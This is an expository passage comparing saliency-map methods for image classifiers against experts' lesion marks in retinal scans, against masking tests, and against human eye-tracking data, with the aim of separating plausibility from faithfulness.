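| Map | Overlap, diabetic retinopathy | Overlap, macular degeneration | Masking, diabetic retinopathy | Masking, macular degeneration |
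|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.05 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| LRP-0 | 12 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Gradient | 10 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Experts' marks | | | 4 | 15 |

Many methods with neighbouring ranks did not differ significantly, but the gradient was significantly worse than the top method in all four columns. LRP-ε ranked above the gradient in every column, which agrees with the ordinary masking tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

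A method's maps can match experts' marks well (plausibility) but do poorly at showing what drives the classifier (faithfulness), and the reverse can also happen. For diabetic retinopathy, SmoothGrad's maps had the second-best match with the experts' marks but the worst result in the masking test, which measures faithfulness. For macular degeneration, integrated gradients had one of the poorest matches but the best masking result.

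Guided backpropagation did well throughout, although its maps barely depend on the trained weights or the class. Retinal lesions are mostly small spots that stand out from their surroundings, so a method that picks out local detail will often find them. The networks also mainly used these lesions, which explains the good masking result. Ayhan and colleagues recommend the method as a starting point for retinal images, but that seems risky for anyone checking whether a network has learned something other than lesions.

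In the masking test on scans for macular degeneration, removing the patches that experts had marked at first lowered the output about as fast as removing patches in the order given by a saliency map. Once the marked fluid was gone, the output levelled off, but it kept falling when the saliency maps determined the order. Ayhan and colleagues conclude that the networks also used the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, whose shape can change with the disease. Because the experts had not marked the fovea, the overlap test would have penalised a map for showing it, even though the network used it.

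Part of the difference arises simply because an expert's mark gives each pixel either 1 or 0. After the marked patches, all the others are tied and their order is essentially random, whereas a saliency map still ranks them. The experts' last place therefore doesn't mean that they marked the wrong areas.

The networks also used less than the experts had marked. They often recognized a large pocket of fluid by its edge, and the maps left its interior blank. If the pocket covers 100 pixels and the network uses only the 40 along the edge, a map that marks exactly those 40 has a Dice loss of 0.43 against the experts' marking. In the photos, the maps mostly showed tiny bulges and hard deposits and often left out large areas of bleeding. The networks only had to decide whether any retinopathy was present, and small signs of early disease are enough for that.

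The masking test has weaknesses too. The networks had not learned to handle patches of noise, so another fill might have changed the ranks, as it did in Poolpol and colleagues' breast MRI study. For diabetic retinopathy, the patches were 64 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image, and the maps were ranked after 40 of the 64 patches had been masked, so a map could do well by locating the lesions only roughly.

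### Where people look

Eye trackers provide another human reference by recording where people look in an image. Researchers blur the recorded points into a map.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, ran deletion and insertion tests on maps of human eye movements as if they were saliency maps. The eye movements came from people who either named the object in the photo or explained why it belonged to its class. The tests used 144 ImageNet photos and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception. The researchers filled deleted areas with random colours and started insertion from a black image.

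The human maps were less faithful to both classifiers than Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Maps from people explaining their answer were more faithful than maps from people naming the object. People naming a zebra can stop looking once they recognize it, but they look at more of its features when they have to explain their answer, and the classifiers may use more of those features too.

Liu and colleagues then adjusted the CAM formula to make its maps more like the human ones, learning eight parameters that set the weights of positive and negative values and the amount of blur. With the data from the explanation task, this raised the correlation with the human maps above 0.7. In most cases it also made the maps slightly less faithful, so training a saliency method to agree with people can make it more convincing but less accurate.

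Object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture, mostly gave the opposite result. In driving scenes, maps of where people looked for vehicles were usually more faithful than the CAM maps, although some CAM variants did better on the deletion test for one of the two detectors. Ordinary Grad-CAM is a weak baseline here, because averaging the gradient over the image discards information about which object the detector was scoring. Within the driving scenes, a closer match with human attention correlated only weakly with a better insertion score (0.09 and 0.18) and not significantly with the deletion score.

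Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared saliency maps with human gaze on images of birds, chest X-rays and faces. They applied Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM to a ResNet-50. For a vision transformer they used a form of LRP that also uses attention gradients, and for Vision Mamba, a network that reads image patches as a sequence, they used another form of LRP. Because Grad-CAM and LRP were applied to different networks, any difference between their maps could come from the networks.

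The gaze data also mean something different in each set. Novices viewed the bird images and had to tell two species apart, and a single radiologist viewed the X-rays. The novices and the radiologist were trying to do what the classifier does, but the people who looked at faces had no task.

Stefani and colleagues report that the ResNet's maps were rather diffuse and matched human gaze well in general settings. For Vision Mamba on natural images, agreement was almost complete on one measure, but the correlation was near zero. This can easily happen with spread-out maps. For example, if a person's gaze is divided over four regions as $(0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2)$ and the map's value as $(0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2)$, the correlation is exactly 0, but the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which compares the two as probability distributions, is 0.985. Two maps that cover most of the image evenly will always look similar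 on that measure.

They also describe an earlier experiment by Hwu and colleagues, who compared LRP maps of a VGG-16 with the gaze of drivers. The LRP maps were more diffuse and noisier than the gaze maps, but agreed with them better when the network was more specialized for the driving task. Since the saliency method was the same throughout, the improvement must have come from what the network had learned.
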